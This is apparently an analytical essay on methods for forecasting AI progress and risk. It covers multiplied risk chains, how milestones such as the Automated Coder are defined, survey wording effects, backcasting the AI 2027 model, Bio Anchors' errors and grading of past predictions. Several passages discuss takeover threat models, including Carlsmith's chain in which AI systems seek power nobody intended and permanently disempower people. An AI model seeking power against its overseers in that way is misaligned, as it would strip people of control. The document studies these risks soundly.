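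Unlike Carlsmith's chain, this one applies to a single attempt, and the equation then multiplies the result by the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts is 64%. Multiplying Carlsmith's 5% in the same way would be a mistake, because his premises already cover all deployed systems together.

Murray and colleagues handle some correlations well. In each run, they take every factor from the same expert, which preserves the links between factors that Froolow's mixing removed. Each step also depends on the benchmark score, so better AI can raise the chances of several steps at once.

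Their treatment of links between tactics is less convincing. They ask experts for the chance that each tactic succeeds given success at the previous one, and say this is equivalent to conditioning on all the earlier tactics. That is true if success at one tactic implies success at every earlier one, but they also say that the tactics needn't be in the order the attacker carries them out. In the example with careless and careful institutions, conditioning only on the previous step gives 17%, compared with 12% for no conditioning and 27% for full conditioning. A badly defended target could link the steps of a cyberattack in the same way, by making them all easier, and the benchmark score wouldn't capture that.

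To save the experts' time, the modellers didn't ask how AI would change factors whose baseline probability was at least 85%. This hardly matters for one step, because going from 85% to 100% raises the chance of success by less than a fifth. But if three steps in a chain start at 85%, leaving them fixed could hide an increase of up to 63%.

Multiplication also magnifies disagreements over the inputs. Nine human experts made estimates for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller companies. For the rest, the modellers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five invented experts, and one human expert reviewed its answers. In the ransomware scenario, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. If all three quantities in the equation were 70% too low, the total would be too low by a factor of 37. In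 practice, the humans' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times the model's.

In the models, the best AI available in late 2025 raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. This result can't be generalised to all cyberattacks, because the modellers chose only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. They also favoured attacks that had been common in the past, so a new kind of attack that only AI makes possible could easily be missing. They call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

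The equation doesn't directly link its four factors either. If a new defence halves the chance of success, expected damage also halves, because the other three factors stay the same. Real criminals might give up, which would reduce the damage further, or make more attempts to compensate. Anyone using the model to compare defences would have to estimate that response separately and change the number of attackers or attempts by hand.

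## Checking what counts as the endpoint

A forecast gives a date or a probability for some event. The modeller has to name the event (AI takes over AI research, say), choose a measurable threshold for it (99% of research tasks), and attach conditions (nobody deliberately slows AI down). Each choice can move the forecast by years, even if the modeller's beliefs about the speed of AI progress stay the same.

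### The events that the main models forecast

| Milestone | What AI has to do | Limits on computing power or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (AI 2027 timelines model) | Do any coding task the company's best engineer can, 30 times as fast | 30 agents per human engineer, on 5% of the company's computing power |
| Automated Coder (AI Futures Model) | Get as much coding done alone as the company's human coders would without AI | 5% of the company's computing power |
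| Superhuman AI Researcher, or SAR (AI Futures Model) | Match the research taste of a team made up entirely of top researchers, and also qualify as an Automated Coder | 1% of the company's computing power for research taste |
| 99% automation (Kwa's model) | Do 99% of AI research and development tasks | None stated |
| 20% and 100% automation (Full Takeoff Model) | Do that share of the economy's cognitive tasks, weighted by value in 2020 | Organisations could profitably switch within a year, with enough chips to replace everyone |
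| TED-AI (AI Futures Model) | Automate 95% of US remote jobs, after three months' preparation | Any tenth of those jobs at once, on half of US AI computing power |

The superhuman coder and the Automated Coder sound alike, but the superhuman coder has to be much cheaper and faster. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate that meeting these cost and speed requirements takes about four months after AI can code well enough, with an 80% range from two weeks to two and a half years. Dropping the requirements would make a forecaster's date about four months earlier, even if their other assumptions stayed the same. The superhuman coder also depends on hardware. A company that doubles its computing power can run twice as many agents on 5% of it, so the same AI might reach the milestone at one company but not at another.

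AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes the Automated Coder as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The company might still get more done with both engineers and AI, so human coders may still be useful at that point.

Kwa presents his model in the METR note as a forecast of the time to an Automated Coder or a Superhuman AI Researcher. Taken literally, his equations never let AI reach either milestone. In the model, AI always leaves some essential tasks undone, so a company with only AIs would finish nothing. The 99% figure stands in for milestones that the model can't represent.

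Takeoff lengths are just as hard to compare. Suppose AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks in 2026, an Automated Coder arrives in 2029, AI can do all cognitive tasks in 2030, and superintelligence arrives in 2031. Davidson measures takeoff from 20% to 100% of tasks, which takes four years here. The AI Futures forecasters report the time from Automated Coder to superintelligence, which is two years.

Modellers also redefine milestones without renaming them. In the AI 2027 work, a Superhuman AI Researcher had to match what a company's best researchers could do if they were 30 times faster and 30 times as numerous. In the AI Futures Model, according to the AI Futures Project, it only has to match the best researchers, without the added speed or numbers.

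### Different dates without a disagreement

In Kwa's model, the choice of endpoint can move the forecast date by years with no other change to the model. With 1/v at the middle of its range, going from 90% to 99% automation takes about a 930-fold increase in effective compute, and going from 99% to 99.9% takes another 730-fold. Effective compute grows about 13-fold a year at the start of his forecast. At that rate, each step takes a little over two and a half years, so the dates for 90% and 99.9% automation would be just over five years apart.

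The choice of statistic can have a similar effect. 2027 was one of the most likely years for the superhuman coder in the AI 2027 models, but Lifland's own median was 2030. When the newer model came out, several newspapers compared the old most likely year with new median dates, which the AI Futures Project called wrong, while admitting that it hadn't reported the old medians very prominently. Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was then mid-2032. Setting that beside 2027 suggests a delay of more than five years, but his median had moved by only about two. (The like-for-like delay was somewhat longer, because the Automated Coder is the easier milestone.)

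In August 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. By November, Lifland and colleagues all thought one would probably arrive during 2027. Anyone who compared the new date with August's forecasts for the Automated Coder would underestimate the change, because the Superhuman AI Researcher is the harder milestone.

### The wording effect in the 2023 survey

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which two descriptions of nearly the same event produced dates 69 years apart. Some respondents were asked about "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others were asked about "full automation of labor", when machines can do the same for every occupation. Both questions included the instruction to "think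 feasibility, not adoption".

| | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| People who answered | 1,714 | 774 |
| 10% chance by | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance by | 2047 | 2116 |
| 50% chance by, in the 2022 survey | 2060 | 2164 |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks. Yet the gap between the two dates was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so it isn't limited to one sample.

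Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities. Only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job they thought would be among the last to become automatable. Thinking of particular jobs may have reminded them of obstacles, such as physical work. Some may also have pictured employers replacing people, despite the instruction to consider feasibility rather than adoption.

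The answer format also made a large difference. Half the respondents gave the number of years until the event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The other half gave its probability after fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For the question about tasks, the 50% point was 17 years away (roughly 2040) in the first group's answers and 34 years away (roughly 2057) in the second's. The published date of 2047 combines the two formats with equal weight.

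Quoting either 2047 or 2116 alone as what experts believe would be a mistake. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists 2047 among its key findings but discusses the effect of wording separately, under limitations. The AI Futures forecasters take the effect of the answer format as a sign that most experts haven't thought much about forecasting advanced AI. That seems right, and it limits how useful either date is for checking a model.

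### Newer surveys

AI Impacts, the group behind the 2023 survey, ran another in 2024. In 2025, its *FAQ* on its methods described the results as coming soon. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports newer dates from the Forecasting Research Institute, which asked its panel of AI experts about artificial general intelligence (AGI) in April and May 2026.

To count as AGI under the institute's definition, a system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A footnote in the same report describes the bar as top human performance, which is higher. The event panellists forecast was more than half of the panel agreeing that such a system exists, which could happen well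 after the system appears.

The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100 and, if it does, a median date of 2050. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore only 40% (80% × 50%). Under the same condition, the experts gave a 75% chance by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% around 2057, assuming it rises steadily in between. These overall chances are approximate because they combine medians from separate questions.

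The date was 2047 in the older survey and 2050 in the newer one, but this difference can't show whether experts became more or less sceptical, because the two surveys had different respondents and covered different events with different conditions.

The same abbreviation can refer to different events in different surveys. In the 2023 survey, HLMI stood for *high-level* machine intelligence and covered every task. In a 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), it stood for *human-level* machine intelligence, which only required beating the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks.

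The public's expectations also vary widely depending on which sign of advanced AI a survey asks about. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 39% of US adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5% of US workers expect it to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. Among Anthropic's staff, the figures were 91% and just over half.

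### When the threshold and the curve interact

Once the event is fixed, the modeller still has to decide how to measure it. Among the AI 2027 forecasters, Jurkovic set the threshold for a superhuman coder at 1.5 months and Lifland set it at ten years. Lifland's figure applies to METR's test tasks and human timings. For real work, timed with the best people and strong incentives, the equivalent estimate was six months. Most of the gap between the two thresholds is therefore a correction for how much easier the test tasks are than the job.

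The table shows how long it takes to get from 15 minutes to each threshold if the first doubling takes 4.5 months. It leaves out AI's help with research and the extra months for cost and speed.

| Threshold | Where it comes from | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Bottom of Lifland's 80% range | 42 months | 28 months |
| 1.5 months | Jurkovic's median | 45 months | 29 months |
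| 6 months | Estimate for real work | 54 months | 32 months |
| 10 years | Lifland's median | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1,200 years | Top of Lifland's 80% range | 104 months | 41 months |

The two medians are about 28 months apart on the exponential curve and about 8 months apart on the superexponential one. Lifland's whole range, from a month to 1,200 years, corresponds to more than five years of calendar time on the first curve and barely one on the second.

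The threshold and the curve shouldn't vary independently, either. Kokotajlo's natural reading of a time horizon is the task length beyond which a company would do better to hire a human. On that reading, the horizon eventually becomes infinite, which an exponential never does. He therefore says that anyone who insists on an exponential needs a different reading, and he was unsure which threshold would go with it.

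Thresholds can also move as AI improves. In early 2026 Kokotajlo cut his requirement for the Automated Coder from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his doubling time of four months, the lower requirement brings the date forward by about six months if growth is exponential. The event he was forecasting stayed the same, and learning more about what AIs can do is a fair reason to revise the estimate of what it requires. But part of the change in the date then comes from the lower requirement rather than from faster AI progress.

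The success rate and the kind of task matter as much as the length of the task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026, on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, AIs would have a 50% horizon of years to decades but a 90% horizon of only hours or days. A ten-year threshold could be close or very distant, depending on which success rate a modeller uses.

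The forecast date is less sensitive to the coding uplift required. Kokotajlo requires an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Raising that to 32, the full model's median in the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update, delays his date by only three and a half months.

### Conditions attached to the date

The AI 2027 forecast assumed no large-scale catastrophes, no serious supply-chain disruption, and no slowdown imposed by governments or AI companies. The supplementary materials for the same group's later forecasts implied that they allowed for non-technical slowdowns, but some of the forecasters were assuming there would be none. In August 2026 the group decided to forecast what happens if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, which it considers more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns are. Before then, a gap between two forecasters' dates could have come partly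 from different assumptions about slowdowns.

To turn such a forecast into a plain prediction, the user has to add the slowdown back:

chance by a date = P(no slowdown) × chance without one + P(slowdown) × chance with one

Suppose a milestone has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one. If the chance of a slowdown is 30%, the overall chance is 45%. A slowdown is plausible enough to include. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, though such support is far from enough to bring a slowdown about.

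The condition is also easy to misread. The AI Futures forecasters mean how fast AI would advance if nobody held it back, not how fast it probably advanced given that nobody did. These differ because governments are more likely to step in if AI is advancing alarmingly fast, so learning that nobody had stepped in would be some evidence that progress had been slow. In November 2026 the forecasters predicted a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and, in the same post, called for an industry-wide pause. These positions are consistent because the forecast describes what they want to prevent.

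Some conditions on a forecast exclude too much. In the METR note, Kwa expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers by 2035, provided that nobody deliberately slows progress and it doesn't hit a wall, meaning something like slower growth in chips and staff from about 2030, with no breakthroughs in AI design and nothing new worth spending on. Many people who predict a later date expect that wall, so a claim that excludes it gives them little reason to change their minds.

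### What counts as a catastrophe

Threat models need the same check. People could survive the permanent disempowerment that Carlsmith uses as his endpoint, so his 5% isn't an estimate of extinction. The 2023 survey also combined the two in a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". AI Impacts gave different versions of this question to random groups, including one limited to the next hundred years, and the median answer to every version was 5% or 10%. These answers varied much less than the survey's dates, but they don't show how much of the risk is extinction.

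The cutoff year can matter more. Carlsmith's 2070 cutoff leaves out the 35% of cases in which the dangerous kind of system isn't possible and affordable by then. If such systems will certainly become possible and affordable eventually, and are just as dangerous when they do, removing the cutoff raises the product of his probabilities from 5.1% to 7.9%. The cutoff also means that postponing these systems from 2065 to 2075 would remove their risk from the total, even if they were no safer when they arrived.

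Deliberate misuse is the other common source of confusion. Carlsmith's steps require AI systems to seek power in ways nobody intended, so they exclude a dictator who uses obedient AI to take permanent control. Froolow's race model classes people using AI to cause mass death as an "unrelated catastrophe". Two modellers who agreed that unintended takeover had a 5% chance and catastrophic misuse a separate 3% could therefore report different AI risks, 5% if they excluded misuse and 8% if they included it.

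When probabilities are very small, the format in which people answer can affect the estimate more than these distinctions do. According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a forum post, an earlier survey by the institute found a median 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 when people answered in percentages. When they answered as "1 in X" and saw examples of other unlikely events for comparison, the estimate was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

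## Testing structure against past data

A model of how AI progress works should fit the past as well as the future. Backcasting tests its fit to the past by starting the model at its usual date, running it backwards and comparing the results with what happened. Many people can judge a model's results for 2022 from memory, whereas nobody can yet check its figure for 2030.

### Running the AI 2027 model backwards

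The AI 2027 timelines model moves forward one day at a time. It calculates the speed of AI research relative to 2024, adds that day's progress to a running total, and uses the total to set the next day's speed. titotal made the time step negative so that the same code ran backwards in time.

In the published code, the speed of software research was

speed = a × (b / a)^x

Here a is the speed at the start of the forecast, b is the speed when the superhuman coder arrives, and x is the share of the progress between those two points that AI has made so far. Before the forecast starts, x is negative. The code then averages the result with a speed of 1 for computing power, which AI coders don't affect.

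With Jurkovic's parameters, the averaged speed in 2022 was about 0.6, which requires software research to have been running at about 0.2. Research with no AI help should have a speed of 1, so a speed of 0.2 would mean that AI was slowing researchers down. Yet Jurkovic had estimated that chatbots and coding assistants sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30% between 2022 and 2024.

The forecasters had tried to build in that estimate by setting a to about 1.1, but the equation still allows earlier speeds to fall below 1. titotal calculated that getting a speed of 1 in 2022 and 1.1 in 2025 would require setting b to 1.17. The model would then match the past, but its superhuman coder would barely speed up research. When a model can match past data only with an absurd parameter value, its equation is probably wrong.

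The forecasters replied that the interpolation bug was largely to blame. The table uses Lifland's values to show the speed of software research in the published code and in the intended version, which interpolates only the part above 1.

| Point in the simulation | x | Published code | Intended version |
|---|---|---|---|
| As far before the start as the superhuman coder is after it | −1 | 0.14 | 1.001 |
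| Half as far before the start | −0.5 | 0.40 | 1.01 |
| Start | 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Halfway to the superhuman coder | 0.5 | 3.06 | 1.87 |
| Superhuman coder | 1 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The versions agree at the start and at the superhuman coder, the only points where the forecasters had entered a number, so checking the parameters would have revealed nothing. A reader could also have taken the 3.06 for a bold forecast, but the 0.14 is obviously wrong.

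Fixing the bug delayed the median date by nine months. The forecasters also made other corrections, prompted by the critics titotal and Peter Johnson and by their own checks. With Lifland's parameters and the simpler method based on time horizons, all the corrections together moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

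The forecasters called this change substantial but normal for a young field, and paid both critics $500. The corrections raised the median wait from 28 to 55 months after publication, but they also brought the model close to Lifland's own median of 2030.

### Good fits by luck

titotal also compared the model's past time horizons with METR's measurements. The superexponential curve fitted poorly, while the exponential one did reasonably well. The forecasters repeated the test with Lifland's parameters and got much the same result. Once they had fixed the bug, the superexponential curve fitted much better, and the exponential one did worse on the three earliest AIs.

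The exponential had seemed to fit past data well because two errors cancelled out. The forecasters had entered a shorter doubling time than the historical average, which makes past horizons too short, while the bug slowed past research, which makes those horizons longer. The forecasters admit that the superexponential's improved fit was also largely luck, since they hadn't run a backcast before publishing. They say that running one would have exposed the bug.

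They also checked the corrected research speeds against six people's estimates of how much help researchers had gotten from earlier AIs. They had collected these estimates before looking at the backcast. The speeds fell roughly within the range of uncertainty. But all six estimates were guesses, and two came from Lifland and Kokotajlo, so the comparison mainly shows that the corrected model agrees with what its makers and a few others believe.

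The result of a test also depends on which data it includes. The forecasters give less weight to AIs older than GPT-3.5, partly because METR tested them on a different set of very short tasks. They doubt that GPT-3's 80% horizon of two seconds is meaningful. When they left GPT-2 and GPT-3 off a published graph, titotal asked why two seconds was meaningless if GPT-3.5's eight seconds was not. titotal also pointed out that the omission made the curve look better. The forecasters may be right about the short tasks, but a tester should decide which data to leave out before seeing the fit.

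### Why a good fit proves little

METR's original data had 11 points. By titotal's count, the equation for the superexponential curve with AI's research speedup has six parameters in simplified form and nine in full, and the "benchmarks and gaps" method adds about five more. Titotal's two curves with only three parameters each fitted these data equally well and then diverged.

More data from the same years wouldn't help much, because the most important part of the model had barely begun to operate. Kwa notes that the effects of automation before 2025 were too small to test. For example, if the superhuman coder speeds up software research by a factor of 3 instead of 8.5, the corrected equation gives an AI speedup of 2.2% instead of 1.2% at the −0.5 point in the table. Nobody could measure that difference, although the two versions differ almost threefold by the time the superhuman coder arrives.

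An assumption that held in the past can also fail later. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Model assumed that current progress was as fast as it would have been with human researchers alone. AI Futures Project then dropped this approximation because AI had begun to speed up progress noticeably.

Suppose effective compute would grow 10-fold a year without AI's help but actually grows 16-fold, and the time horizon doubles three times a year. Each doubling then takes 0.4 factors of ten of effective compute, but the old method would estimate 0.33. At the actual growth rate, it would forecast the sixth doubling from now four months too early. A backcast to years when AI gave almost no help would not have revealed this error.

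### Did Bio Anchors have a wrong number or a wrong structure?

Cotra's Bio Anchors, from 2020, is old enough for people to check several of its inputs against later data. A simplified version of its method is

years to arrival = log(compute required / compute available) / log(yearly growth in effective compute)

The largest training run at the time, for GPT-3, had taken about 10^23 operations. Cotra averaged several estimates, or anchors, of the compute required to train transformative AI, giving more weight to the more plausible ones. Some start from the human brain and vary the length of the tasks that the AI must learn to plan. Another counts all the computation in animals' brains during evolution, most of it in nematode worms. Cotra's median date for transformative AI was about 2050.

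Scott Alexander, who also wrote the text of the AI 2027 scenario, argues in the Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that Bio Anchors went wrong mainly because of one number. He relies on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared the growth rates in Bio Anchors and Davidson's Full Takeoff Model with newer data from Epoch AI. Both models assumed that algorithms improved 1.3-fold a year, but the newer figure was threefold. The physical computation used in the largest training runs had also grown somewhat faster than either model assumed, partly because companies trained for longer.

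The next table uses the simplified formula to test Alexander's diagnosis. It assumes that AI needs 12 orders of magnitude more effective compute than it had in 2020, the rough figure he mentions, and that growth stays constant.

| Growth rates used | Effective compute per year | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.6-fold | 22 | 2042 |
| Newer figure for physical computation only | 4.7-fold | 18 | 2038 |
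| Newer figure for algorithms only | 8.3-fold | 13 | 2033 |
| Both newer figures | 10.7-fold | 12 | 2032 |

The rate of algorithmic progress accounts for most of the difference. At these growth rates, a tenfold error in the compute requirement moves the date by only one or two years. When Crox put the newer figures into the Full Takeoff Model, which adds automation to the same basic approach, the model's date moved from the early 2040s to about 2030.

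Cotra's number came mostly from a study of six image-recognition systems, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had fallen 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. She lowered that rate because progress on a narrow, well-defined task might be unusually fast, and said she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. Keeping 1.7 would have moved the first date in the table only to 2038.

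Later research found that the apparent rate of algorithmic progress varies about tenfold between tasks. On easy tasks, researchers have already found most of the improvements, while the most advanced AI still has plenty of room for more. The mistake was partly structural, because Bio Anchors uses a single rate for all tasks, which makes a study of image recognition look like reasonable evidence about transformative AI. If the rate had depended on the task, Cotra would have had reason to ask whether the study applied.

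Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, also complained that the model gave single values to core variables such as algorithmic progress, instead of distributions that change over time. Users could change these values, but the published range of dates didn't include uncertainty about them. According to Astral Codex Ten, the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast in 2026.

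David Schneider-Joseph raised a more basic problem in a comment that Alexander featured in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had estimated that the algorithms of 2020 were about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, partly by comparing other technologies with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of those comparisons would have given almost the same answer 20 years earlier or later. But algorithms can't have been equally far behind the brain in 2000 and 2020 if they improved in between. At Cotra's own rate they would have improved by 2.3 orders of magnitude over those 20 years, and at threefold a year by 9.5. The estimate therefore has very little information about the algorithms of 2020 in particular. The 15-nanosecond test showed a similar fault in the AI 2027 curve, whose result hardly depended on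 how good AI was at the start.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, rejected the whole approach. He didn't trust the anchors, and he expected a new kind of AI that the model couldn't represent as faster algorithmic progress. Similarly, nobody in 1900 could have built an aeroplane by making existing machines more efficient. He also expected AI earlier than Cotra did, because he thought that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find a better one first.

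Alexander replies that no such change had happened by 2026. Progress had stayed fairly smooth, and more computation had kept producing better AI, as Cotra had assumed. He gives Yudkowsky credit for expecting transformative AI earlier, but thinks existing methods will probably produce it.

A critic of Alexander's account replied that such a change had happened when AIs began to reason for longer before answering. By the critic's estimate, GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. If so, much of the recent progress came from something that Bio Anchors doesn't measure. A commenter defended Cotra by arguing that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person. On that view, longer reasoning gave roughly two years of nearly free progress but didn't replace the long-run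 trend.

The two sides also disagree about the stranger anchors. Alexander points out that the highest and lowest ones roughly cancel out. If Cotra had used only the most plausible one, a human brain with a planning horizon of hours to days, her result would barely have changed. This doesn't reassure the critic, because the same process produced both the nematode estimate and the estimates that Alexander trusts.

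Another possibility is that Cotra's sense of a reasonable date influenced her inputs. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, a reader suggested that if she had used the right rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else to keep the date respectable. Alexander doubted this, because Cotra had only one suitable study. The reader replied that when she shortened her timelines to 2040 in 2022, she listed about five changes to the model, and none simply raised the rate of algorithmic progress. These changes show that she could have reached an earlier date in several ways, though they don't show bias.

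Alexander's diagnosis seems to explain most of the error in the date, since the newer growth rates are measurements and the formula is simple. It is much less certain that the repaired structure is sound. AGI hasn't arrived, so he tests the structure by showing that its corrected date of 2030 agrees with forecasts made in 2026. Those forecasts aren't fully independent, because the AI Futures team took many of its modelling choices from Davidson, who had built on Cotra.

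### Grading the AI 2027 scenario

The AI 2027 scenario made dated predictions, so its team could compare them with events. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) gave each quantitative prediction a pace, where 1 means events moved as fast as the scenario predicted and 0.5 means they moved half as fast. In February 2026, the overall pace was about 0.65.

| Prediction | Scenario | Outcome |
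|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The overall figure depends on how the results are averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the team averaged by category to keep that subject from dominating. This gave 58% to 66%, depending on the exact method. Counting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

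The choice of curve matters just as much. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical model run that reached the superhuman coder in March 2027, the scenario's date. It was growing at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the scenario's website, which contained a drawing error. Progress was therefore either about on schedule or about a third slower than predicted, depending on which curve one treats as the prediction.

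In the August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project put the pace at roughly 70% to 90%. The team had removed some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so this doesn't necessarily mean that progress had sped up since February. Some predictions about events had clearly failed. In the scenario, China merged its AI projects by mid-2026 and gave them priority for computing power, but the team saw no sign of this.

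If progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. Progress can be slower than in the scenario and still faster than the forecasters expected, because their median forecasts were later than the scenario's dates. Kokotajlo's median for the superhuman coder, for example, was 2028 when they published the scenario.

### What a match in pace can show

A pace close to 1 is evidence that the forecasters got the speed of progress roughly right, but it is much weaker evidence that their equations are correct. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and AI experts had expected too little progress, while the leaders of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic. These leaders' public forecasts seldom come with a model,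 so it is possible to get the pace about right without any equations.

Repeated gradings could in principle test the shape of a scenario's curve. The pace of real progress relative to the scenario should stay constant if only the curve's speed is wrong, but drift if its shape is wrong. If the scenario followed the AI 2027 superexponential curve while real horizons kept doubling every 4.5 months, the pace would be 92% after one year, 81% after two and 71% after three. Between the gradings of February and August 2026, it would have fallen by only about six percentage points, which is far less than the difference between the averaging methods and too little to detect from the gradings so far.

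The starting point can also distort a score. The lowest score in February, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up software research. In a discussion at Second Thoughts, one of the graders attributed this mostly to the team having lowered its estimate of how much AI was already speeding up this research in early 2025.

Suppose the scenario has AI's speedup rising from 1.1 to 1.3 in a year, and the true figure at the end is 1.13. The speedup rose by 15% of the predicted amount if it started at 1.1, but by 65% if it started at 1.0.

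### The first real test of automation

By November 2026, the same measure was five months ahead of the scenario, with a speedup of 1.7. Lifland and colleagues based that figure on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which tentatively attributed perhaps 80% of the doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress to AI. For the assessment, a small team spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees.

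Cotra (2026) wrote about the same findings in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, noting that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

This kind of evidence was missing before 2025, when automation had too little effect to measure, and what exists now is imprecise. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimated acceleration ranges from a factor of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. If AI caused 80% of that smaller acceleration, measured on a logarithmic scale, it would have contributed a speedup of about 1.3, not 1.7. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check which figure is best.

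Lifland and colleagues used the estimate to filter simulations from the AI Futures Model, keeping only those in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 in November 2026. In those runs, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. When they also required a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, the median date was later, because the runs that met both conditions were accelerating less sharply.

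Filtering finds the parameter values that best match recent events, but every remaining run uses the same equations. This matters here because fewer than 4% of runs reached the speedup the filter required, even with Kokotajlo's settings. In a typical run that passed the filter, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. If something missing from the model caused the speedup, the filter would still select runs that reached it for the wrong reason.

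Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks that more computing power for experiments probably contributed to Anthropic's acceleration, although METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main explanation. He also points out that the evidence concerns only the automation of AI research. In the AI Futures Model, getting from a superhuman researcher to an AI that outperforms experts at nearly everything mostly requires more AI research. People who expect a longer wait often think that it also requires data from other kinds of work, which may be slow to collect, so Anthropic's acceleration gives them no reason to change their minds.

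## Comparing rival structures and deciding how far to trust them

Several structures usually fit past data about equally well, so a modeller can build rival versions and compare their forecasts. If the forecasts agree, the assumption the versions differ on hardly matters for this forecast. If they don't, the range of forecasts from any one version understates the uncertainty.

1. Replace one structural choice and leave the rest alone.
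2. Recalibrate the new version to the same present-day data as the original.
3. Replace several choices together, because changes can reinforce or cancel each other.
4. Compare the spread between versions, each at its central parameter values, with the spread that parameter uncertainty produces within one version.

Kokotajlo's forecast of the Automated Coder uses three numbers and can be calculated by hand. Coding uplift starts at 2 and has to reach 20, and uplift minus one doubles every five months, so the forecast is 21 months. In one rival version, uplift itself grows exponentially, rather than uplift minus one. In another, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

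Recalibration is easy to skip, and here it reverses the result. Applying the five-month doubling time to uplift itself, instead of to uplift minus one, gives 17 months, which is earlier than the original. But if uplift is 2 and uplift minus one is doubling every five months, uplift itself is growing at a rate that would double it in ten months. Recalibrating to that rate gives 33 months, a year later than the original.

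| What grows | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift minus one | 21 months | 17 months |
| Uplift | 33 months | 28 months |

If the five-month doubling time could be anything from 3.5 to 7 months, the original version gives 15 to 30 months. At their central values, the four versions give 17 to 33 months, so structure adds about as much uncertainty as the parameter does. Varying both gives 12 to 47 months, more than twice the spread of the original version.

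titotal made a broader comparison in 2025, with six curves that each arguably fit METR's time horizons. The dates are for the superhuman coder, using the AI 2027 forecasters' own thresholds.

| Curve | Argument for it | Jurkovic's threshold | Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | The earliest AIs were too weak to count | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027 superexponential, with research speedup | The forecasters' own | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
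| Fast exponential | The pace of 2024–25 is the new normal | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Quadexp | Simplest gradual speedup that fits all the data | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's exponential | The long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Logistic | Growth soon stalls, here at ten hours | Never | Never |

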